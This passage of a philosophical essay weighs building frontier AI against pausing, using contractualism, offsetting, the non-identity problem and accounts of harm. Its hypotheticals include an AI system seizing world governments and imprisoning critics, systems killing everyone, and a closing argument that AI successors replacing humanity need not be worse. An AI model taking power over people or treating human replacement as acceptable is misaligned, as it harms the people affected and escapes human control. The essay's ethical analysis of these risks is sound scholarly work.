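Whether a risky act seems justified can depend on whether we judge it ex ante, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what actually happens to them. In Scanlon's example, which Unruh discusses, building a bridge will make travel more convenient but might kill a worker. Beforehand, each worker faces only a small risk, and the project seems permissible. But if we knew that a worker called Fred would die, it would seem wrong to send him to work on the bridge to spare travellers a detour. Scanlon suspects that we accept the risk only because we assume the builders have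 taken proper precautions.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) develops an ex ante view, on which the strength of a person's claim depends on how an act changes that person's expected well-being. This view suggests a defence of building. If an act leaves each person's prospects at least as good as any alternative would, nobody seems to have grounds to complain, even if it later kills some of them. Building seems to meet this condition, given Bostrom's very high break-even risk. MacAskill and Mogensen consider whether meeting it could remove the constraint on doing harm, since everyone would have had reason to accept the act in advance.

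But his figure compares launching with never launching, and uses an average lifespan. Building now would not improve everyone's prospects compared with a ten-year pause. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 1 per cent chance of dying in the next ten years. In the worked example, building now gives her a 5 per cent chance of dying. If she waits, her chance of dying during the pause or in the later launch is about 4.7 per cent, so she is slightly safer with the pause. An 85-year-old, however, is likely to die before the pause ends.

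The young woman therefore has a complaint against building now, and the old man has one against waiting. If AI could save him, his complaint looks much stronger. An ex ante contractualist who compared only these complaints might side with him, although an ordinary sum of expected deaths could favour the pause. But siding with him would not show that the constraint no longer applied, because the young woman could still object that the developer was risking her life for someone else's benefit.

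Other contractualists would assess the complaints differently. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that actually happen and the risks that people have to live with. People could then complain about living for years under the threat of an AI catastrophe, even if it never came. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for discounting complaints by the objective risk rather than the risk as it appears to someone with limited information. For AI, the two could differ greatly, because whether a model will attack people may depend on dispositions that it acquired in training but that no test has yet detected. A developer who estimated the risk at 5 per cent might then be releasing a system that was almost certain to attack, or one that was almost certain not to. If objective risk determines what we can justify, the developer might be unable to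 tell whether it could justify the release.

### An ambulance that won't stop

MacAskill and Mogensen think that better prospects for everyone are not enough to lift the constraint. They use Frances Kamm's case Ambulance, in which a town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will prevent it from stopping for a pedestrian if running that person over is necessary to save a larger number of patients being rushed to hospital. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everybody's chances of survival. Using it still seems wrong, apparently for the same reason that driving on in Rescue is wrong.

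A defender of ex ante justification might reply, as Frick does in a similar context, that the AI is standing in for a human driver and must obey the same moral limits, so the town is wrong to use it to get around a rule that binds people. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case in which the law requires every vehicle to drive itself, and the town wants this ambulance only because it carries patients more efficiently. Using the ambulance still seems wrong.

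Ambulance is good evidence against the view that better prospects always lift the constraint. But the ambulance in that case is built to kill pedestrians whenever that would save more patients. Towns are permitted to buy ordinary ambulances, even though these occasionally hit people. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI would usually be more like an ordinary accident, since a developer doesn't need to kill anyone to cure cancer. Someone could therefore accept the verdict on Ambulance and still think better prospects can justify a risk of accidents.

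This defence depends on precautions, as in Scanlon's bridge example. A town could hardly defend buying an ordinary ambulance if it refused to wait for someone to test the brakes. Building, as defined here, means going ahead without waiting for further safety work, so a developer can use this defence only if it has already done enough.

Unruh explains the case differently. She thinks the constraint applies to each harm separately, even when people gain overall. Suppose a company's product increases the risk of one cancer and reduces the risk of another by the same amount. The constraint still counts against selling it, even though customers are no more likely to fall ill. Similarly, the special ambulance makes people more likely to be run over and less likely to die for lack of treatment. The constraint would not count against buying another ordinary ambulance if the town also trained its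 drivers, so that people were no more likely to be hit by an ambulance than before.

On this view, building frontier AI remains subject to the constraint even if it raises everyone's life expectancy, because it adds a risk of death from AI while reducing the risk of death from disease. The constraint can still be outweighed, depending partly on the size of the benefits.

### Can a developer offset the risks it creates?

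Unruh's view of Ambulance is part of her broader account of offsetting the risks we impose. In her case Making Good App, Clara has an app that tracks how likely her behaviour is to harm others. When she drives home after drinking or plans to puncture her ex-boyfriend's tyres, she presses a button. The app then changes her other behaviour, for example by making her buy more fair-trade products, until her total risk of doing harm returns to its previous level. Clara still seems to have a reason not to drive drunk, because the pedestrian she might hit does not benefit from her fair-trade purchases.

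In Pollution, Anna's factory legally releases toxic waste into a river, and the danger to the people on its banks depends on the total amount in the water. She decides to release more but also installs filters that immediately remove as much as she adds, so nobody is in greater danger than before. Anna may have other reasons to clean up the river, but the constraint on doing harm doesn't seem to count against her new plan.

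These cases are a problem for two familiar readings of the constraint. If the constraint requires people to minimise the harm they do over their whole lives, it doesn't count against what Clara does. If it applies only to the choice they are making now, it counts against Anna's extra waste regardless of the filters.

Unruh instead proposes a relation-centred view, on which we have a reason against any behaviour that makes us more likely to do a particular harm to a particular person. Clara puts pedestrians at greater risk and helps other people in other ways, so the constraint applies to her. Anna leaves each resident's risk of poisoning unchanged, so it doesn't apply to her. It would apply if she filtered only one side of the river, or if she reduced air pollution instead, because each resident would still be more likely to be poisoned.

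A company that trains a more dangerous model and donates its profits to hospitals is like Clara. A company that makes its model more capable and adds safeguards that fully cancel the additional danger is like Anna, provided the safeguards work from the day of release. If it promises to add them six months later, people face a higher risk in the meantime. The safeguards also have to protect everyone the new model endangers. If the model helps criminals attack any business, but the company gives defensive tools only to its largest customers, other businesses still face a higher risk.

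The same disagreement affects the worked example. Counting only the one-point difference assumes that the company treats a catastrophe it might cause in ten years as seriously as one it might cause today. If the constraint applies only to the present choice, the 320 million expected deaths from building later may count merely as harm the company allows itself to do. At a weight of five, building now then counts as 2,000 million deaths and pausing as at most 920 million, so building now always comes out worse. The result is the same if a different company would build after the pause. But on the relation-centred view, the company should consider how much building now increases each person's risk of being killed by the company. That risk rises from 4 to 5 per cent for someone who would live through the pause, and from zero to 5 per cent for someone who would die before it ends.

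### Fighting one risk with another

Solar geoengineering raises a similar problem. It would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, but it might also change rainfall and ruin harvests. In *Starting a Flood to Stop a Fire?* (2014), David Morrow applies the doctrine of doing and allowing to geoengineering. If the doctrine is right, geoengineering would not be justified just because it caused somewhat less harm than it prevented, since the harm it caused would weigh more than the harm it prevented.

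People who want to build frontier AI to prevent pandemics or wars need to meet the same standard, and in one respect their case is harder to make. Countries that have emitted large amounts of carbon dioxide helped cause the warming that geoengineering would reduce, so they may owe protection to the people that warming threatens. An AI company did not cause cancer, so it can't give the same reason for building AI to cure it. The company's position is closer to that of those countries when the danger comes from its own earlier models.

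Unruh's distinction also helps here. A country that removes its own carbon dioxide from the air does roughly what Anna does with her filters. Reflecting sunlight counteracts the warming but leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, and it may cause new droughts for some people. An AI company can likewise repair or withdraw a dangerous model, or release a more capable one to defend people against it. If the new model exposes hospitals to a kind of attack that the old one could not carry out, the constraint applies to that risk even if the hospitals are safer overall.

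## When the choice decides who will exist

The people at risk in the examples so far, such as an 85-year-old patient or a resident beside a polluted river, would have existed whatever anyone decided. But many future people would be born under only one of the two choices, building or pausing, so it is hard to say that either choice made them worse off.

### The Risky Policy

Derek Parfit illustrated the problem in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* with a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. We tell her to wait, because she could give her child a better start in life when she is older. But a child conceived years later would grow from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. The son she has now could never have had that better start. If his life is worth living, her decision was not worse for him.

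Some philosophers think you could have grown from different cells. Parfit replied that this makes little difference, because even they accept that if your mother had conceived some months later, the child would not in fact have been you.

Large decisions change the timing of conception for many couples at once. During the British miners' strike of 1974, television broadcasts ended an hour early, which according to Parfit affected thousands of conceptions. The effect spreads as the children marry and have children. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

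In Parfit's case Risky Policy, a community chooses between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least two centuries. The risky one makes people slightly richer during that time, but later causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. In the best-known version, an earthquake releases radiation from buried nuclear waste. The victims' lives were worth living until then, and none of them would have existed under the safe policy. The non-identity problem is that choosing the risky policy seems clearly objectionable even though it was worse for nobody.

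Parfit compared this with a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later, the tank leaks and kills thousands of people. Parfit assumed that the same people would have been born if the technician had checked the tank, so the technician's laziness made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Some people think this makes the technician's choice more objectionable than the community's. Parfit was inclined to think that it makes no difference.

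Parfit supported this with an example of two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying. The other would advise women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that they would have a healthy child instead of a different, disabled one. Each programme would result in 1,000 healthy children being born each year instead of 1,000 disabled children, but there is money for only one. Only cancelling the first would be worse for any particular child. Parfit thought the two programmes equally worthwhile, though he knew people who disagreed.

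A dangerous AI system could closely resemble the buried waste. Suppose a company releases a model that other companies build into power grids, banks and water supplies. It makes people richer for a century, but a hidden fault eventually causes it to cut off the water to several cities, and thousands die. The people who gained from the model lived before the disaster, and the victims would not have existed if the company had paused.

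Unlike waste, though, an AI system can be repaired or switched off by later generations, who would share the responsibility if they left it running. Many people also expect the danger from AI to come much sooner. A catastrophe in 2035 would mostly kill people who are already alive, since everyone who will be ten or older by then has already been born. Risky Policy is a good model only for a danger that stays hidden for a long time.

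### Four people

Imagine that the choice affects four people. Mei is alive now. Tomas has not been conceived yet but will be born whether we build or pause. Rosa will exist only if we build, and Kofi only if we pause.

In a later paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit separated "mixed" cases, in which some people would exist either way, from "pure" ones, in which the two outcomes would have no people in common. The choice between building and pausing starts out mixed, because people like Mei and Tomas would exist either way, and becomes purer as they die. The number of people would probably differ too, which Parfit thought raised the hardest questions.

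MacAskill and Mogensen consider how an ordinary act, such as driving to the supermarket, can change who is born. The drive slightly delays other drivers, and a delay of a few milliseconds can decide which of some 200 million sperm fertilises an egg. They estimate that an act has probably altered a conception once it has affected 700,000 days of people's lives. But they expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone the act affects owes their existence to it. Until then, some of the people affected would, like Tomas, have existed anyway.

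A rough calculation supports this. Suppose an act alters one conception, and the resulting person's descendants double in number every 30 years. They would outnumber the eight billion people alive today after 33 generations, or about a thousand years. In reality these people would also affect other couples' lives, so the change would spread faster. Even so, many of the victims of Parfit's technician might well have been born whether or not he checked the tank.

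Frontier AI's effects on who exists would not have to spread from a single conception. If the technology slightly changed one day for a billion people, the number of days affected would be more than 1,400 times MacAskill and Mogensen's figure. McMahan (2021) thinks it reasonable to suppose that, 100 years after large changes in energy and social policy, the vast majority of people would be different from those who would otherwise have existed.

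We can model the change. Let q be the share of conceptions in each generation that the choice alters directly. Someone will be born either way only if both of their parents would be, and if the choice doesn't alter their own conception. If couples form at random, the share of generation n who would be born either way is

(1 − q)^(2ⁿ − 1),

where generation 1 is the children of people alive now.

| Share of conceptions altered directly | Children of people alive now | Great-grandchildren | Fifth generation |
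|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 93% | 73% |
| 10% | 90% | 48% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | Almost none |

At 30 years a generation, the great-grandchildren would be born about 60 to 90 years from now, and the fifth generation about 120 to 150 years from now.

If AI changed when people work, where they live or how they meet their partners, it could easily alter more than half of all conceptions. Since a difference of milliseconds can change which child is conceived, AI might alter nearly all conceptions once it was part of almost everyone's day. People like Tomas would then mostly be children conceived in the first few years after the choice. AI seems more likely to have this effect within decades than over centuries, but this is a guess.

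The length of the pause affects how quickly this happens. A ten-year pause would change daily life for most of the world. Anthropic's six-week delay might at first make little difference to anyone outside the industry. But even a small difference in when people receive a new technology would eventually lead to different people being born.

### Three accounts of harm

The counterfactual account makes harm depend on what would have happened otherwise, as the case of the assassin Sassan showed. Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin defend non-comparative accounts, on which an act harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state, whatever the alternative was. For Harman, pain, injury and illness are typical bad states. Shiffrin thinks harm mainly involves frustrating someone's will or their ability to act on it.

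In her thesis and in *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (2022), Unruh defends a hybrid account that combines a non-comparative account of harm with a comparison over time. On this view, someone suffers harm if they are badly off in some respect or if their well-being is lower than it was before.

Each half of the hybrid account covers a case that the other misses. Suppose a brilliant professor takes a drug that lowers his IQ by a few points. He is still very intelligent, so he isn't badly off, but he seems to have been harmed. The comparison over time explains why. The non-comparative half covers people who were never better off. Unruh (2024), in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, gives the example of Dylan, who is born with a painful condition because his mother, Celia, took a medication before she became pregnant.

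The next table assumes that all four people have lives worth living. The counterfactual column shows whether our choice could harm them. The other columns show when they would suffer a harm, but not who did it.

| Person | Counterfactual account | Non-comparative accounts | Unruh's hybrid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei, alive now | Building harms her if a pause would have spared her an injury; pausing harms her if AI would have cured her | She suffers harm if she is injured or ill | She suffers harm if she is injured or ill, or loses well-being she once had |
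| Tomas, born either way | As for Mei, and either choice harms him if it gives him a worse start in life | As for Mei | As for Mei, but a worse start is a harm only if he is badly off |
| Rosa, exists only if we build | Building does not harm her | She suffers harm if the system injures her, or if she falls ill | The same, or if her well-being falls during her lifetime |
| Kofi, exists only if we pause | Pausing does not harm him | He suffers harm if he falls ill | The same, or if his well-being falls during his lifetime |

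The accounts also differ about losses that don't injure anyone. Suppose building frontier AI leads to a world where AI systems make all the important decisions and people live comfortably but have little influence. On the hybrid account, people who lose their influence during their lives suffer a harm if the loss lowers their well-being, but comfortable people born later may not. Unruh accepts that harm can't explain why we should give future people a good start in life, and thinks such a duty would have to come from beneficence or justice. Shiffrin could say that everyone who can't direct their own life suffers a harm, whenever they were born.

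Death is a problem for both non-comparative and hybrid accounts of harm, which matters a great deal here because an AI catastrophe might kill people instantly and painlessly. Dead people are not in pain, and it's doubtful that they are in any state at all. Matthew Hanser proposes treating harms as events, so that death counts as a harm because it is the loss of someone's vital powers. Unruh replies that it is just as odd to say someone loses something at the moment they cease to exist. She adds that her hybrid account could adopt any solution that works for either of its two halves.

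Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg argue that the hybrid account fails to count death as a harm, and that it wrongly counts people as harmed in cases of temporary benefits. For example, if a company gave a village a free AI tutor for a year and then withdrew it, the children could end up no worse off than before, but the hybrid account would imply that they had been harmed. *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* defends the account against both criticisms. 本間's Japanese article *害のハイブリッド説の批判的検討* argues that this defence fails and that the account doesn't explain what all harms have in common.

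### If nobody is worse off

Suppose the faulty system blinds Rosa when she is 40. On the counterfactual account, she can't complain that we built it, because her life is still worth living and she would never have existed if we had paused. She could complain only if her life as a whole were worse than no life, for example if the system kept her in misery from birth. Likewise, if we pause and Kofi dies at 60 of a heart disease that AI would have cured, he can't complain that we paused. If we had built AI, somebody else would have received the cure, and Kofi would never have existed.

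If our choice harms neither Rosa nor Kofi, the doctrine of doing and allowing doesn't apply to them. It still applies to Mei and Tomas, so step 1 of the argument against building still holds for catastrophes in the near future. But in two centuries there will be hardly anyone like Tomas, so the argument will apply to almost none of the victims of a catastrophe then.

This doesn't show that building is better, because if Rosa's blindness no longer counts against building, Kofi's heart disease no longer counts against pausing. Parfit (2017) came to think that existence is a benefit, and argued that morality should recognise such "existential benefits". That doesn't favour building either, because building would give this benefit to Rosa and pausing would give it to Kofi.

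We can still compare how good people's lives would be in each possible generation. Parfit thought the objection to Risky Policy had to rest on this comparison. He claimed that it is bad if the people who live are worse off than the people who might have lived instead. His later version, Principle Q, concerns only people's welfare, not how they came to be badly off. If we rely on Principle Q alone, a pause has no special advantage for the distant future, because a plague we released would be no worse than an equally deadly one we failed to prevent.

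Woollard thinks Principle Q leaves out the difference between doing and allowing harm. *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* (2012) describes another Earth where people have not polluted. In 300 years, a supervolcano there will cause as much warming as our pollution will cause here, and preventing the eruption would take about as much effort as stopping our pollution. Principle Q gives both populations equally strong reasons to act. Woollard thinks our reasons are stronger, because we would be doing harm to our descendants, while they would only be allowing harm to theirs.

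As a test for readers who are unsure, she imagines someone from 2312 travelling back in time. She thinks the traveller could legitimately use force to stop us from polluting, but not to make the people on the other Earth deal with the volcano. If so, the two cases must differ morally even though both choices affect who will exist.

In another of Woollard's cases, pollution makes people suffer for a time but teaches scientists how to protect a later generation from a natural disaster. Overall, the people who exist are better off than those who would have existed without the pollution. Principle Q implies that we should go on polluting, but Woollard finds it difficult to decide. AI could present us with the same choice if a disaster in one generation taught people how to avoid a worse one later, though the victims of the first disaster would still seem to have a complaint.

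Woollard can't see how to add a constraint to Principle Q, because the principle compares the people who live with other people who might have lived. She thinks a constraint needs a victim, since it has to be based partly on something about the victim.

### A weaker reason against building

On a non-comparative account, Rosa is a victim because the system blinded her, and blindness is a bad state for her even though she owes her existence to the same company. Hanser reaches this result by asking separately whether someone has suffered a harm and whether an agent is responsible for it. If a toxic leak makes people ill, we can normally answer both questions without knowing who else might have been born.

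David Boonin objects that this begs the question. The ordinary leak may be wrong because it makes its victims worse off, and if so, the same conclusion doesn't follow for victims it doesn't make worse off. Woollard replies with a case like Sassan's, in which Adam seems to harm Victor by shooting him even though another gunman was about to shoot him.

But she accepts that it matters whether the victim is worse off. Suppose Victor is about to be shot, and Adam can save Sarah only by doing something that kills Victor first. Parfit thought Adam should save her, and that the fact that he would be killing Victor was irrelevant. Woollard agrees that Adam may save Sarah's life, but says he may not kill Victor to spare her a scraped knee, so it must matter that he would be killing Victor. If nobody else were about to shoot Victor, Adam would not be allowed to kill him even to save Sarah and another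 person.

Woollard concludes that non-comparative harm solves only part of the non-identity problem. Polluting harms future people, which is a reason not to pollute, but this reason is weaker than we thought. Large benefits to others could outweigh it. Harman also thinks that harms matter less when the victims owe their existence to the harmful act, but "not very much" less. Woollard suspects that Harman underestimates the difference.

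If Woollard is right, the argument against building is weaker. In the last section's example, killing someone weighed five times as much as letting someone die. But saving one life is enough to justify killing Victor if he is about to die anyway. If the same were true of Rosa's generation, a developer would need to save only about one person for every person it expected to kill in the distant future. The benefits also matter more here than in Risky Policy, because people who want to build AI hope it will save lives, while the community in Risky Policy gained only a slightly higher standard of living.

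However, Rosa's case differs from Victor's in an important way. Victor dies even if Adam doesn't shoot, but if we pause, Kofi's generation will live instead of Rosa's, and the system will not attack them. Woollard allows that pollution may differ from her shooting cases in some way that strengthens the reason against it, and she doesn't reject Principle Q altogether. So a defender of pausing could combine two reasons against building, that it would harm Rosa and that it would put her in the place of people who could have lived without that harm. It is an open question whether the two together are as strong as the reason against harming Mei.

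In *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, Hurley and Weinberg suggest another way to explain Rosa's complaint. They argue that non-identity is a problem for theories that require us to bring about the best state of affairs. A deontologist can hold that we owe something to each person whatever the outcome, so we can wrong people without making them worse off. On this view, a company that knew about the fault and released the system anyway might wrong Rosa by disregarding her.

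### Parents and their children

The best-known difficulty for non-comparative accounts is ordinary procreation. Every child will sometimes be ill or in pain, and would not be if their parents had not conceived them. If creating someone who will suffer counts as doing harm, all parents do serious harm to their children.

Few people believe this. Parfit describes a second fourteen-year-old girl, who will soon become sterile and can have a child only if she has one now. She would give her son a poor start in life, but she could not wait and give another child a better one. Parfit thought there seemed to be no objection to her choice, provided her son's life would be worth living and having him would not be worse for anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives a more everyday example. Your parents might have had taller, stronger or healthier children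 with other partners, but that hardly shows they were wrong to have you.

Defenders of non-comparative harm can reply that harming someone is sometimes justified. A surgeon who removes a patient's appendix causes a lot of pain but does nothing wrong. They then have to explain why this justification works for parents and surgeons but not for polluters. Woollard mentions three differences that might explain why it works for surgeons. The patient would be badly off without the operation, whereas people who are never conceived are not badly off. The surgeon clearly benefits the patient, while it is hard to claim that polluters benefit the people who exist because of them. And if we stop polluting, other people will benefit from existing, but nobody gets a comparable benefit if the surgeon refuses to operate.

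People who are never conceived are not badly off, but this doesn't help parents, since a couple who decide not to have a child don't leave that child badly off either. The point about other people works better. The girl who will become sterile could not have a different child later, so she is like the surgeon, while the girl who could wait is like the polluters. Building is also like polluting, because Kofi's generation would exist if we paused. But this explanation, like Parfit's, depends on who might have lived instead, and no longer only on what happened to the victim.

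The accounts of doing harm suggest another answer. If a child catches measles, the parents have not started the outbreak. On Foot's account, they had a child, and a separate sequence then harmed that child. If Rosa catches measles, the AI company is no more responsible than her parents are. But if the company's system blinds her, the company both affected which child her parents conceived and started the sequence that injured her. This answer is incomplete, since some diseases are inherited and everyone dies. But it shows how someone could think that building harms Rosa without thinking that all parents harm their children.

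### Whether pausing harms the people it brings about

Kofi's death from heart disease is a harm on both the non-comparative and hybrid accounts. The pause contributed to it by leaving the world without a cure and by changing the timing of conceptions so that Kofi was born.

A company that leaves the world without a cure by pausing its own work at most allows harm. A state that bans the work prevents other people's rescues, but not Kofi's, because he would not have been born without the ban. Changing who is conceived is harder to classify. On Bennett's test, pausing might count as making Kofi exist, because almost anything else the company could have done would have led to different people being born. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that this doesn't follow for every event in the history a choice brings about, because some events would have happened under most of the alternatives, even if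 the exact combination would not. That may be true of somebody dying of heart disease in a given year, but probably not of Kofi's existence.

Even if the company made Kofi exist, it did not give him heart disease. His parents did far more to bring him into existence, and we don't say they did harm when he fell ill at 60. If someone insists they did, then building does the same sort of harm to Rosa whenever she falls ill, and this harm counts against both choices. Rosa's blindness would still be a further harm, and a pause does nothing comparable to Kofi. On a non-comparative account, then, building can do harm to people it brings into existence, while pausing does not.

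The original decision to pause doesn't really allow Kofi's death either, since nobody could have prevented it by choosing differently then, but a later decision might allow it. Suppose Kofi is 30 when his government votes to extend a ban on frontier AI. He is already alive, as Mei was when the ban began, and if building would produce a cure within 30 years, extending the ban is worse for him. The government can't justify the extension by telling him that he owes his life to the ban, because ending it now would not undo his birth.

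Similarly, when Rosa is 39, the company or its successor could still repair the system that will blind her a year later. If it knows about the fault and does nothing, it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, like a technician who neglects the tank when its future victims are already alive. She then has a complaint on the counterfactual account too, and the company would be letting itself harm her. But if the company has published the model's weights or gone out of business, there may be nobody who can repair the system. Rosa's only complaint would then be against the people who released it before she was born.

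## Extinction and people who never exist

Rosa can complain about her blindness because she is alive to suffer it. If the system had killed everyone before she was born, neither she nor anyone else of her generation would have existed. Extinction is the worst outcome of building and the one many supporters of a pause fear most, yet it seems to leave hardly any future people to whom step 1 could apply.

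Extinction combines the loss of everyone alive at the time with the loss of everyone who would have been born later. If an AI system killed eight billion people, its developer would clearly have done harm to each of them. But someone who is never conceived is not in a bad state, and it is hard to see how they could be worse off than they would otherwise have been. On most accounts of harm, then, the absence of later generations harms nobody. Tomas would be born whether we built or paused, as long as building left somebody to be his parents. If building kills everyone first, then he also exists only if we pause, like Kofi.

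So a constraint on doing harm seems to protect future people more clearly from disasters they live through than from a disaster that stops them from being born. The philosophers discussed here don't draw this conclusion about AI, so it needs testing on cases.

### A tyranny and two extinctions

Suppose a company's AI system takes control of the world's governments in 2040 and stays in control for centuries. People have enough to eat, but the system decides where they live and work and imprisons anyone who criticises it. Rosa goes to prison at 30. On a non-comparative account, she suffers harm because imprisonment is a bad state to be in. If the system made people so miserable that their lives were worse than no life at all, they would be victims on the counterfactual account too. With a population of eight billion and a lifespan of 80 years, about ten billion people would be born under this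 tyranny every century.

Suppose instead that the system kills everyone in 2035. Most of the victims are already alive. The future people among them are the children born between now and then, about 1.2 billion at the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year. The constraint forbids killing any of these people, but far fewer future people would be victims than under the tyranny.

If harm to future people were all that mattered, a developer whose system was about to go wrong should prefer that it kill everyone at once than that it leave survivors whose descendants would live under a tyrant. The constraint doesn't allow this, because people alive now would be victims too. But most people would still think extinction worse than a mild tyranny, and harm to future people doesn't explain why.

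In the third case, the system works well for decades and then kills everyone, painlessly, in 2090. Everyone who will be under 63 that year has yet to be born, so most of the victims are future people. This case causes the most trouble for the accounts of harm, although it looks easy. If building altered half of all conceptions in each generation, only about one in eight of the grandchildren of people alive now would have been born either way. A typical victim therefore owes her existence to the decision to build. If her life was worth living until 2090, the counterfactual account implies that building did not harm her. Non-comparative accounts avoid that result, but they have trouble explaining why a painless death is a harm.

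It is hard to believe that these people are not victims. If someone buries a bomb under a playground and it explodes 30 years later, he has killed the children there, even if his digging slightly affected which children were born. One solution is to ask whether the attack harmed them, rather than whether building the system did. If Rosa is 40 when the system attacks her in 2090, she could have lived another 40 years without the attack, so it makes her worse off. On the accounts of doing harm discussed earlier, a company does the harm when its own system attacks people by itself. A defender of the counterfactual account could object that the company's only act was building the system. But we can be more confident that the bomber harmed the children than that any theory of harm is correct.

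### What would be wrong with extinction

Many people think human extinction would be a tragedy, but they agree less about why (Mogensen, *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*). Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four possible reasons in *What's wrong with human extinction?*: extinction would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and inflict psychological trauma.

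Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Scanlon does not let people reject a moral principle because it would destroy something of impersonal value, such as civilisation. Nor can people who never exist reject a principle that allows us not to create them, since they never bear any burden. She adds that existence is something a person needs in order to have interests, not an interest itself.

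On this view, a developer whose system killed everyone would have committed a terrible wrong, but the wrong would be mass killing. Extinction would be much less troubling if it happened because people freely stopped having children. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro interprets Finneron-Burns as finding no obvious moral objection to extinction of this kind.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. They use Parfit's idea that existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. On their view, if we could have created a person with a good life and did not, we failed to do something that would have been good for them, and this failure is a kind of harm.

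Finneron-Burns worries that such claims would make almost everything wrong, because even everyday activities prevent some possible people from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that these claims can weigh less than those of people who actually exist. Even if they are right, their answer does little to extend the constraint to people who never exist. If we build, Kofi misses a benefit, which counts for less than a harm under the harm-benefit asymmetry. A pause would also deny Rosa existence. Extinction differs only in denying existence to everyone who might have lived later.

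On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Frick defends a related idea, that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. One of Frick's reasons is that when we decide how much to spend on safer roads, we count the people we save but ignore their descendants. Beard and Kaczmarek think we ignore them because we know so little about how their lives will go. When we can predict our effect on future people, as in genetic screening, we do count their well-being.

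Frick nevertheless thinks extinction would be bad. He believes humanity is valuable for its own sake, because of capacities such as reasoning, making music and responding to moral reasons.

Total utilitarians think that every happy life makes the world better, so they would count the absence of all future lives as an enormous loss, even though it would be bad for no one. Henry Sidgwick called ending humanity "the greatest of conceivable crimes". According to a Queen's University summary of his paper, Owen Clifton objects that this view does not explain why losing a utopian future matters terribly while losing a dystopian one does not. A dystopia might contain more total happiness than a utopia, for instance if many more people lived in it. A total utilitarian might then have to prefer the AI tyranny, with its ten billion people a century, to a small and free society.

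### Whether it matters who ends humanity

If the loss of later generations is impersonal, it may not matter whether we cause it or let it happen. If Woollard is right that a constraint needs a victim, there is no constraint against causing this loss. Extinction is a poor test of her view because it normally involves killing people. Even a chemical that only made everyone infertile would harm the people who wanted children.

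Suppose a flood is about to ruin two great paintings that nobody owns, and you can stop the water only by stuffing a third, equally good painting into a gap in the wall. Most people would probably sacrifice the third painting, but hardly anyone would push a person into the gap to save two others. There doesn't seem to be a constraint against destroying one painting to save two, though we may think badly of someone who destroys paintings for fun.

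If the same is true of later generations, a pandemic that ended humanity during a pause would be as bad in this respect as an AI system that did so. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of extinction from AI by one percentage point, but leaves a 0.3-point risk of extinction from pandemics that AI would have prevented. The pause then reduces the chance of losing later generations by 0.7 points. If safety research lowered the risk from AI by only 0.2 points, the pause would increase that chance by 0.1 points. The extra weight given to doing harm would apply only to the people a catastrophe killed or injured.

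Frick's view might lead to a different answer. He says we can respond to something's value by cherishing, protecting and respecting it, without wanting more of it. Destroying humanity seems more disrespectful than failing to save it, and since there is only one humanity, we can't ask whether it would be right to destroy one to save two. But in *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which disappears unless new trees replace those that die. If respecting humanity means keeping it going, letting it die out would also be a serious failure.

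### The price of a delay

The best-known figures for the impersonal loss come from Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each. More than ten trillion potential lives would then be lost for every second of delay in settling these stars. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

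These numbers seem to favour building as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Suppose the future could last T years. A delay of d years costs at most d/T of its expected value, and lowering the risk of extinction by Δ gains Δ of it. The delay is therefore worthwhile whenever

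d < Δ × T.

If T is a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's figure was over ten million years. A ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one in a hundred million. When we counted only people alive today, even a one-year delay had to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile.

This exchange rate applies only if the delay is temporary. Bostrom's term "existential risk" also covers anything that would permanently and drastically limit what intelligent life could achieve, which a permanent ban on advanced AI might do. A ten-year pause would not be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction from 5 to 4 per cent but had a 2 per cent chance of leading to such a ban.

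Bostrom's argument also doesn't rely on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A utilitarian who accepted it would favour building immediately if waiting made extinction more likely. They would also approve of killing a million innocent people to lower the risk of extinction by a tiny amount, which a constraint on doing harm would normally forbid.

For someone who cares only about people who exist or will exist, Bostrom's essay concludes that avoiding extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else, if nobody alive today would live long enough to benefit from settling space. He estimated that in that case each person alive today would lose about 40 years of life on average in a sudden extinction. He put that loss in the same range as the harm done by poverty, hunger and disease.

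### If AI carries on without us

Barnett argues that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a hidden preference for the human species. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end civilisation, whereas AI systems that wiped out humanity might build their own civilisation and spread across the universe. If their welfare matters as much as ours, an impartial utilitarian has no basic reason to prefer a future full of humans. Bostrom's larger estimate in "Astronomical Waste" already counts minds running on computers, although he meant human minds.

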